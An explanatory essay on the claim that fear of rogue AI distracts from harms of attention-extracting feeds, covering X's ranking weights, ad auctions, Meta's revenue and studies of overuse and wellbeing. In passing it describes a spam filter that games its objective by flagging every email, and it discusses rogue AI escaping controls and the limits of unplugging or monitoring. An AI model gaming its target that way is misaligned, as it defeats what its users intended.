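# Fear of Rogue AI and the Harms of Technology That Extracts Attention and Money

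## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Some critics of the technology industry argue that people fear the wrong kind of artificial intelligence. They think fear of the malevolent machines in film and fiction diverts worry from ordinary commercial software, where it belongs, and above all from recommendation systems funded by advertising. These systems, such as those behind YouTube's suggested videos and the Facebook feed, choose and order what each user sees by predicting how that user will respond. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a full statement of the argument in her 2017 TED talk, *We’re Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*. She said that people who voice fears of AI very often picture humanoid robots running amok. She allowed that the Terminator "might be something to consider" but called it a distant threat. She most feared that people in power would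 use AI to control and manipulate everyone else, and she pointed to companies that capture data and attention and sell them to advertisers, including Facebook, Google and Amazon.

Tufekci starts her explanation with the supermarket checkout, where sweets sit at a child's eye level so that the child will pester a parent. She calls this a persuasion architecture. A shop has to build the same one for everybody, but software can fit one to each person, on a private screen, for billions of people. Her example is the sale of plane tickets to Las Vegas. Marketers used to guess at the likely buyers, such as men between 25 and 35 or retired couples. A machine-learning system uses past records to find what buyers had in common and scores new people accordingly, and its programmers cannot readily say which traits it has picked up. Tufekci imagined such a system finding people with bipolar disorder who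 were about to enter a manic phase, when they tend to overspend, which could happen without anyone at the company knowing. The case is hypothetical, and she supported it with an anecdote about a computer scientist who told her that he had detected the onset of mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared, and had decided not to publish.

Her account of YouTube is also partly conjecture. After she watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies for her research, the site began to play her white supremacist videos, each more extreme than the last. Similarly, a video about vegetarianism led to one about veganism. She suggested that more extreme videos keep people watching while Google serves them advertisements, but she presented this as her belief, since the algorithm is proprietary.

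In her talk, Tufekci worried more about politics than about lost hours and impulse purchases. She said the same machinery works "whether you're selling shoes or whether you're selling politics", and that a government or a demagogue could rent it or take it over. She blamed the business models of Facebook and Google and did not accuse anyone at either company of malice. She also argued that either Facebook is a giant con whose advertisements do not work, or its power to influence people is of great concern. That choice is too stark, because an advertisement can repay its buyer by shifting a small share of purchases, which would make Facebook neither a fraud nor able to steer people at will.

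### Malice and misalignment

Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. A company can count these within seconds, but it cannot easily tell whether somebody spent an evening well. Engagement therefore often serves as a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. If *E* is the engagement that a system predicts from showing a person an item, and *V* is the item's worth to that person on reflection, the system shows the items with the highest *E*. This suits the user only if those items also rank high on *V*.

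Cassie Kozyrkov, a writer on data science, gives the example of a spam filter in *Forget the robots! Here's how AI will get you*, published in Towards Data Science. A manager asks for a filter that will catch as much spam as possible. A human developer would understand what the manager meant, but a learning system given the same words as its target can get a perfect score by flagging every message as spam, and soon no new email arrives. This is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, with or without ill will. The owner would lose the same mail if a malicious filter hid the messages to cause harm, so a machine's lack of ill will does not prove that it is safe.

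A feed that maximises viewing time may be misaligned with the interests of the person watching even though it does exactly what the company that owns it wants. Better engineering alone will not fix that, because the company does not want to change what the feed maximises.

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its authorised limits and against human interests. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes nearly the same definition from the "doomsayers" it criticises. The two ideas often appear together, but an AI system that escaped its controls and emptied a firm's bank account would be rogue without posing an existential risk.

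### The machine villain in fiction

The film villain is the malevolent form of rogue AI, and stories like it are much older than computers. The psychologist Iris Berent traces them in *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, a 2020 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times. In Jewish legend, the golem, a figure of river clay brought to life by magic, rebels, as does the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Later examples include the robots and computers of *I, Robot*, the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix*. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, adds that many films about nuclear danger after 1945, including *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk.

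Berent also offers a psychological explanation for the fear. People intuitively sort the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds and move by themselves. A machine that behaves intelligently fits neither group. People keep the two categories anyway, credit the machine with a mind of its own, find the mixture frightening, and take their fright as a sign that it means them harm. This may well be how the fear arises, but that does not settle whether it is justified, and Berent acknowledges that her account does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. Her case against a rebellion relied on the weakness of AI at the time, and its example is now dated: an assistant that, when asked for restaurants other than McDonald's, gave a list of McDonald's.

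Scholars of the subject tend to think the rogue AI villain misleads people. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described the dominant stories about AI as polarised between threat and miracle cure, and as a distraction from what the technology can do. The interviews show what specialists believe about public stories, but the researchers did not study the stories themselves or measure their effect on people.

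### Four claims

Critics usually present the argument as a single thought. It contains four claims:

1. People who worry about AI mainly fear the machine villain.
2. That fear has weak support.
3. The harms of commercial technology are real and large. They include attention extraction, which is design that obtains more of a user's time than the user would choose on reflection, because that time earns revenue, and money extraction, which is design that obtains payments a user would not make if informed and undistracted.
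4. Concern about rogue AI reduces the attention, law or money given to present harms. This is the distraction claim.

Each claim can be true while another is false. If most people worry about their jobs or about fraud, and hardly think of the Terminator, the claim about public fear fails, but the feeds do just as much damage. If AI systems really are liable to turn on people, feeds could still be harmful, and Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME essay of August 2023, that both dangers deserve discussion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, critiques two 2025 publications which predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would destroy humanity or make it obsolete. He argues that their case lacks empirical support, but a reader could accept his whole argument and think the complaints about social media are overblown too.

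The distraction claim depends a little more on the other claims, since it requires both a worry and a harm that the worry distracts people from. The worry can be well-founded and still draw attention away from other problems, and an unfounded worry doesn't necessarily do so.

Separating these claims matters most when deciding what to do. The claim about commercial harm is enough to argue for regulating feeds. Arguing that people should talk less about rogue AI also requires the claim that such talk distracts from commercial harm, and probably the claim that the fear is weakly supported, because few people would stop discussing a serious danger merely because the discussion took up time.

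### From advertising to bias, and back

The distraction claim is older than Tufekci's talk, and at first it had little to do with advertising. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article, that hand-wringing over superintelligent machines was a distraction from sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that classify people. That October, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, by Crawford and Calo (2016) in *Nature*, argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

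Lê Nguyên Hoang, in *A rant against robots*, shares Tufekci's interest in YouTube but reaches a very different conclusion about research. He wrote for people who already worry about advanced AI, and he complained that they illustrate it with robots. He argued that the money and influence lie in ranking and moderation algorithms, and that the first algorithm with superhuman planning ability will probably resemble YouTube's recommendation system more than any robot. He also thought that picturing a robot gives people false comfort, because they imagine they could unplug it or catch it saying something suspicious. A system that runs in many data centres has no single plug, and no human could check more than a tiny fraction of the millions of recommendations YouTube makes each minute. Hoang accepts that present algorithms do harm, but he rejects the idea that existential risk is a fantasy. He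 thinks feeds make the best case for alignment research, the work of making an algorithm's goals match people's own. His point about unplugging is weaker than he makes it, because he compares YouTube with Bitcoin, whose designers intended that no small group could stop it, whereas one company owns YouTube and can change or withdraw it.

The argument spread in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives began to publicly warn of catastrophe. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors answered in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research body that Gebru founded. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse, and that responsibility lies with the builders of AI systems,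 not the systems themselves. The harms they listed were worker exploitation, mass data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power. In May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science".

At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. In an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher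 Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* that it was absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. They added that, in risk management, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They thought *Nature* had come nowhere near showing that extinction from AI was improbable enough to ignore.

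Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a longer case for the editorial's side in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that AI depends on people for its power, chips and raw materials, so people would have many chances to step in before it could cause extinction. They would let some research on the danger continue but would not make it a global priority, because governments and academics have limited attention. Their priorities include surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, biased models, lost jobs and manipulation. They describe manipulation as the work of people who misuse AI models, such as scammers, rather than as part of how a feed normally operates.

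Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told Strickland in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* that the "x-risk" (existential risk) that concerns her is the risk of "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. In TIME's interview *Joy Buolamwini*, she cites discrimination in health care, education and employment, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face recognition error. A year later, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), on the medical journal BMJ's blog, raised similar concerns about AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the displacement of creative work, misinformation, privacy and bias.

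These lists hardly mention attention or spending. The plainest reference from 2023 comes from Price and Connelly, who mentioned algorithms "designed to addict people to their devices" while arguing against the distraction claim. Critics who agree that talk of rogue AI is a distraction therefore disagree about what it distracts from. A wrongful arrest is strong evidence for Buolamwini's version of the claim, but it doesn't show whether a video feed harms the people who watch it.

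Tufekci returned to the subject on 2 December 2025 in a keynote to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, concerns "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", meaning systems that fall short of human ability but make it easy to fake effort, authenticity and sincerity, on which much social trust depends. Her research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, returns to advertising in its *Executive Summary*. The group expects at least some companies to carry the engagement model from social media into chatbots and calls this "the current urgent challenge", while granting that many risks of powerful AI deserve attention.

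When a member of the NeurIPS audience complained that everyone already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, Tufekci disagreed. She answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction," according to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, which drew on a report in *The Atlantic*. Tufekci was giving her impression of the debate and offered no count to support it.

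## How do advertising-funded feeds turn attention into revenue?

An advertising-funded feed is free to use, and the company that runs it earns money by placing advertisements among the posts. The more posts people look at, the more advertisements the company can sell. X, formerly Twitter, gives the best public view of how such a feed works because it has published parts of its code since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version of that code assembles the For You feed, which X shows by default. X has since replaced some of this software, but the code it released in 2026 follows much the same steps.

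### One visit, step by step

When a user opens the app, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find the others, X turns the user's past activity and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

A recommender that describes each user with one list of numbers may place someone who watches both cookery and football at a point between the two, with few good videos of either kind nearby. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which comes from TikTok and is unrelated to X, describes a model that generates several points for each user, so that it can search near cookery and near football separately. In live tests on one category of TikTok content, the model raised engagement with that category by about 4.1% and overall engagement by about 0.01%. Both figures measure engagement, so a model that held people's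 attention without pleasing them could have achieved the same results.

X then removes unsuitable candidates, such as duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A model predicts how the user would respond to each remaining post. In the notes that accompany its code, X (2026) lists 15 predicted responses. Most suggest interest, such as liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it or following its author. Four suggest displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

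The software combines these predictions into a single score for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first, with a few adjustments. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the code that X released in August 2026, describes several of them. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author. It also lowers the score of each additional post by the same author and spaces out similar posts, which adds variety but slightly reduces the total score.

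Advertisements reach the feed separately from ranked posts. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, X inserted them at fixed positions among those posts. The May 2026 version also tracks sensitive posts to keep advertisers' names from appearing beside them.

The app records what users do as they scroll. The model uses each user's history to rank the next set of posts, and engineers use these records to retrain the model. If a user replies to an insulting post, the model becomes slightly more likely to predict that they will reply to similar posts. X says it has removed all its hand-written measures of relevance and most of its rules of thumb, so people's past behavior largely determines what they see next.

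### The ranking formula

X calculates the score as follows:

*score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)*

The model predicts the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights. An example with invented figures shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a pretty photograph, with a predicted 10% chance that the user will like it and a 1% chance that the user will reply. Post B is a provocative question, with a predicted 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

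If likes and replies have equal weight, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so the photograph comes first. If a reply counts 15 times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + (15 × 0.03) = 0.49, so the question comes first. For the same user and the same posts, the order changes once a reply counts more than three times as much as a like.

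None of the 15 predictions is about whether the user will be glad an hour later to have seen the post. A company that wants the score to reflect this has to find a way to measure it, then give it a weight.

### The weights that platforms have disclosed

Facebook made a change of this sort in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and gave comments and shares more weight relative to likes. The announcement gave the direction of the change but not the weights.

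Twitter revealed more in 2023. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a document released with the code weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, and 150 times as heavily if the post's author engaged with the reply. At 27 to 1, post B in the example would beat post A by 0.85 to 0.37. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark, by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not, so authors could buy a larger audience. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but its model still receives the author's checkmark status and may give it some weight.

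The 2025 code contained 30 weights, but X had set them all to zero in the public version. X published working values on 13 August 2026. The table compares them with values from early December 2026 that Mick gives in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick is a commentator who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, so his figures are less authoritative than a statement from X would be.

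| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Compared with a like | Weight, December 2026 | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 | not listed | not listed |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86 | −55.72 | −79 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62 | −31.2 | −44 |
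| Mute the author | −58.8 | −118 | −58.8 | −83 |
| Report the post | −234 | −468 | −234 | −331 |

The weights in X's August release multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. X added a note the next day to explain this, Antipov reports, because some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so X needs a large negative weight for reports to have any effect. A 10% chance that a viewer will like a post adds 0.05 to its score, and a 0.01% chance that the same viewer will report it subtracts about 0.023.

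These negative weights can reverse a ranking. With the August values, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If B also has a one in a thousand chance of being reported, it loses 0.234 and falls well below A. VietTimes' *X hé lộ bí mật thuật toán* takes the weights as a hint that "ragebait", posts written to make people angry, may not be a good way to win followers. That is true of posts that make people report, mute or block the author, but many people who argue online do none of these things, and the formula scores an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

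"Not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December. Mick presents the December weight as a tougher penalty because it went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight of a like grew faster.

X has also focused more on how long people spend on posts. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, described one model that would better predict how long people view a post and another that would find posts they are likely to read to the end. He also claimed that the time users spend on X was reaching new highs almost every day. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified his figures, and that a heated argument can keep people reading just as a useful explanation can. By December, according to Mick, X was giving a post a bonus of 0.385 when it expected a user to open it and stay for at least ten seconds.

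Even with the published weights, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it made public. X has also withheld the systems that use its AI model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company says spammers and other bad actors could use the details to get around those rules.

### The advertising auction

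Ranking determines which posts people see. A separate auction usually determines which advertisements appear between them, and it takes place in the moment before an advertisement loads. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tells advertisers that it considers the bid, the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the advertisement. In simplified form:

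*value of an advertisement = (bid × predicted probability of a response) + quality*

Suppose a shoe shop offers $40 for each sale and a games company offers $4 for each installation of its game. For one user, the platform's model predicts a 0.05% chance of buying the shoes and a 1% chance of installing the game. Leaving quality aside, the shoe advertisement is worth 40 × 0.0005 = $0.02 and the game advertisement is worth 4 × 0.01 = $0.04. The game wins, although its maker bid a tenth as much. If many people hide the game advertisement, the platform might subtract $0.03 for poor quality. The shoe shop would then win, and the platform would accept less money now to avoid annoying its users.

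Targeting lets a platform sell the same space for more, because the platform can better guess who will respond to each advertisement. Suppose a second user has been reading about marathons and has a 0.2% chance of buying the shoes, which makes the shoe advertisement worth $0.08. If the platform shows the game to the first user and the shoes to the second, the two advertisements are worth $0.12 in total. If it cannot tell the users apart and shows both of them the shoes, they are worth only $0.10. This is Tufekci's point about plane tickets to Las Vegas, put in terms of money.

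The winner of this type of auction typically pays about what it takes to beat the runner-up, which may be well below its own bid. Prices therefore also depend on how many advertisers want to reach the same person. In October 2025 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that the average price of its advertisements had risen because of stronger advertiser demand. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss* also reports her saying that conversions (the installations or purchases advertisers want) rose by nearly 3% after Meta began using Lattice, a model that predicts how well advertisements will perform, for advertisements that promote apps.

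### From minutes to revenue

A feed's advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

*revenue = users × minutes per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement*

If any one of these factors rises by 10% and the others stay the same, revenue rises by 10%. The others do not always stay the same, because too many advertisements per minute may drive people away. A company can add minutes without driving people away if it finds posts that they stay to read or watch.

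Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for July to September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of this, according to ABP Live's *Meta Q3 Earnings* (2026), or nearly 98%. An average of 3.64 billion people, nearly half the world's population, used at least one of Meta's apps each day in September. Advertisers therefore paid Meta only about $17 per daily user over the three months, or about 19 cents a day.

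Meta showed 10% more advertisements over the year, and the average price rose by 14%. Together, these increases raise revenue by about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25), which accounts for almost all of the growth in advertising revenue. For the previous year, Meta (2025) reported 14% more advertisements at a 10% higher price, and revenue also grew by 26%.

The number of daily users grew by 3%, so new users account for only a small part of the latest increase in advertisements, and the average user must have seen about 7% more than the year before. That 7% could reflect longer visits or a denser supply of advertisements, which Meta's results do not separate. Its executives attribute some of the increase to longer use. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's rival to X (BestMediaInfo,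 *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*, 2025). A year later Meta said that its spending on AI was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization".

Meta tells its shareholders that better recommendations keep people on its apps longer and that this earns it money. That is firmer evidence than Tufekci's conjecture about YouTube. But people also spend longer with things they enjoy more, so the figures alone do not prove attention extraction.

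### Features that make stopping harder

Ranking makes the next post more appealing, and other features of a feed affect whether people stop scrolling. Suppose a person reaches a natural break after every screen of posts and has a 10% chance of leaving at each one. That person will see 10 screens on average, because the average is 1 divided by the chance of leaving. If a design change halves this chance to 5%, the average visit doubles to 20 screens and the person sees twice as many advertisements, even if the posts are no better.

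Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Older websites divided their lists into pages, and readers had to press a button to see the next one, which gave them a moment to ask whether to continue. With infinite scroll, users have to decide when to stop without that prompt.

**Autoplay** starts the next video when the last one ends, so viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue. People often stick with the default, especially when they are tired, so autoplay may have the most effect late in the evening.

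**Notifications** give people a reason to return after they have stopped using an app. Someone who opens the app to see a friend's new photograph also opens the feed. Notifications therefore add visits, while infinite scroll and autoplay make each visit longer. Many notifications are useful, since people want to know when a friend has written to them. A notification about a stranger's popular post has much less to do with the user's own plans.

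**Variable rewards** are rewards that arrive unpredictably. Psychologists have long known that animals fed after only some of their responses keep responding for longer once the food stops than animals fed every time. Feeds are similarly unpredictable. A very funny post may follow a dull one, so a few dull posts in a row give the user little reason to stop. Writers often compare feeds to slot machines because of this uncertainty, although a gambler can lose a month's wages in an evening, while somebody scrolling a feed mostly loses time. Nobody has to plan the uncertainty, because posts vary in quality anyway. X probably makes the next post harder to guess by moving similar posts apart.

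### The companies' reply

Technology companies say they rank posts by more than clicks and time spent. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched, and Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time. Few people see these surveys, so the companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer. They can then give the predicted answers their own weight in the ranking formula, alongside likes and replies. Companies also run long experiments to see whether users still return weeks or months later, and they rank spam and clickbait lower.

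There is good evidence that platforms sometimes give up engagement for these aims. Zuckerberg said he expected Facebook's 2018 News Feed change to reduce the time people spent on the site. X's large negative weights also push down posts that would otherwise score well. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X describes one label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Threads went further in February 2026 and began letting people describe in words what they want to see, using a feature that shares its name with the paper *Dear Algo* (2026).

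Each of these measures corrects some faults of counting clicks, but none matches what users want. A survey usually covers one post or video. Somebody could watch 60 short videos, give each four stars out of five, and still regret the hour. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. The company decides how much weight the answers get, so a survey can be accurate and still make little difference to the order of the posts.

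Long-term retention is a better test of whether people value a feed than a single evening's viewing time. Clickbait may increase clicks this week but drive users away within months, and a company that measures retention will notice. But people may also return because their friends use the app, or because they have a self-control problem, meaning they use it more than they wanted to beforehand. Someone who repeatedly deletes an app and reinstalls it a month later still counts as a loyal user. Each return visit is also another chance to show advertisements, so retention gives the company no reason to help people who would like to visit less often.

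Companies can use quality measures to deal with bad posts, but not to determine when someone has seen enough good ones. For example, a well-made documentary that autoplays at one in the morning would pass any test for spam or clickbait.

Some of the difficulty would remain without advertising. Substack, a newsletter company, takes a share of what readers pay writers, and it runs a feed called Notes to help writers find subscribers. Escape the Cubicle's *I Just Learned How Substack’s Notes Algorithm Really Works* reports that Mike Cohen, Substack's head of machine learning, said rival feeds are largely built around time spent, because more time means more advertisements. Cohen was promoting a competitor to those feeds, but Meta's statements to investors support much of his description. Substack has less reason to keep people scrolling, but a subscription is also a proxy objective, since somebody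 can pay for a newsletter every month and never open it.

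## Do feeds built to hold attention harm their users?

Researchers have to answer three separate questions about feeds built to hold attention: whether people use them more than they want to, whether using them lowers wellbeing, and whether the cause is ranking or social media in general. These questions are separate because someone can spend longer on a feed than she meant to without feeling worse, and someone else can feel worse because of what his friends post, regardless of the order. The evidence is firmest on unwanted use. Researchers know less about wellbeing, and most experiments on ranking concern political hostility rather than mental health.

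### Use that people did not want

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured unwanted use with a randomised experiment. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and each participant installed an app that recorded screen time. They counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Because they left out TikTok and included browsers, which are not feeds, their results describe tempting phone apps in general more than ranked feeds.

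For three weeks, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use. The group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Use is therefore partly a habit, and people who cut down now find it easier to use less later.

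The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool. People who are content with how much they use an app have little reason to pay for software that locks them out of it, so this is good evidence of self-control problems.

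Allcott and his co-authors also give a larger estimate, which other writers usually quote, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They calculated this by taking the 22 minutes that the limits saved and using an economic model to add the effect of habit, since using the apps more today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. The model assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem, which is cautious, but it also assumes that demand follows a straight line and that habits fade at a steady rate. The 22-minute figure is more reliable, though it too comes from volunteers whom the surveys guided through setting limits. People who found the tool on their own in a settings menu would probably have used it less.

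Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief on the same experiment, puts the unwanted time below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

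Neither experiment varied autoplay, infinite scroll or ranking, so it is unknown how much of the 31% comes from design and how much from boredom or the pull of friends. To find out, the 2026 brief suggests separating features that lengthen use because people enjoy them and would choose them again from features that lengthen it even though people would switch them off if they could decide in advance. Only the second kind fits the definition of attention extraction, and a company that measures only minutes of use cannot tell the two apart.

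### What users would pay to keep a feed, or to lose it

People who overuse a service may still value it highly. Economists test this by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give it up. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 to name a price for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would then draw a random offer and make it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept it. Students did best to answer honestly, because asking for too much risked missing a good offer and asking for too little risked having to accept a bad one.

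TikTok users wanted $55 on average to go without the app, and Instagram users wanted $47. These sums are large for free products and are the strongest evidence that feeds do people good. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. They put the yearly loss from self-control problems at $20.3 billion, about $80 per American user, so on these figures overuse takes away only part of the benefit.

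Bursztyn and his colleagues then changed the question. They asked what students would pay, or would need to receive, for all participating students at their university to deactivate their accounts together. TikTok users would now pay $24 on average to make this happen, and Instagram users would pay $6. The change of sign makes sense because the two questions compare using the app with different alternatives:

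*value to one user = (wellbeing with the app) − (wellbeing without it while others use it)*

*value of the app's existence = (wellbeing with the app) − (wellbeing when nobody has it)*

For TikTok the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, so the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. For Instagram the difference is $53. The researchers call this a product market trap, a product people use because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. People with good self-control can still be caught in one, and a time limit on one person's phone would not get that person out.

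In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions about map apps, and users wanted to keep those even if everyone else lost them too. A general dislike of technology therefore does not explain the results for TikTok and Instagram. The true share of trapped users is uncertain, though even a third would be high for a product that people open every day. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The results also changed when the researchers asked more plainly whether students would prefer a world without the app. Among TikTok users, 33% said yes, although 60% had been willing to pay for a joint deactivation. Among Instagram users, 57% said yes and 46% had been willing to pay.

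Fear of missing out was the most common reason that trapped users gave for staying. That fear does not depend on a ranking system. A student who isn't on Instagram would miss a party announced there even if Instagram showed posts in chronological order.

### Wellbeing after people quit

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of quitting social media, run in the weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one week. Because both groups were paid to quit, the researchers could compare five extra weeks off the platform with five weeks on it. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but those at universities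 had the final say over the analysis and the text.

At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Facebook users who had stayed away scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, and Instagram users scored 0.041 better. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to above 52.4% of it. The average effect on the three feelings was about the same as if 4 in every 100 people had moved up one step, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so quitting Facebook gave about 22% of the benefit of a treatment and quitting Instagram about 15%.

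The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is weaker, and it no longer met the researchers' standard once they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested in the trial.

People who quit Facebook moved about three-quarters of the time they had spent on it to other apps, and people who quit Instagram moved all of it. The trial therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with whatever people open instead, and it might have found a larger or different effect if they had spent that time away from their phones. The results also reveal little about people who would not quit for $25 a week, who may include the most attached users. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study.

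Other trials found effects of similar size. An earlier experiment by some of the same economists found that four weeks without Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.09 SD. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, overall wellbeing also rose by 0.09 SD in the group paid to cut down, mainly because its members could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change by a statistically significant amount. Neither did overall wellbeing in the group given only the limit tool.

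Four experiments published in 2026 found no benefit from asking people to limit their social media use. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports that researchers asked more than 870 young adults to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most did not manage it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need*, they had been using social media for nearly three hours a day, and only 10% of the 346 people with time limits in the first three experiments stayed under 30 minutes for even one week. In the fourth experiment, two people met the 60-minute target every day. The results are strong evidence against telling people to cut down as a remedy, but they don't show much about the effect of actually cutting down, because so few people did.

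A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* followed nearly 2,400 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media often and had raised levels of depression, anxiety or stress, according to HealthDay's *Cutting Back On Social Media Could Ease Depression, Anxiety In Young Adults* (2026). About 14% of them became infrequent users, and their symptoms improved. Cutting back may have helped them, but the study was not an experiment, and people who are already recovering may go out more and scroll less.

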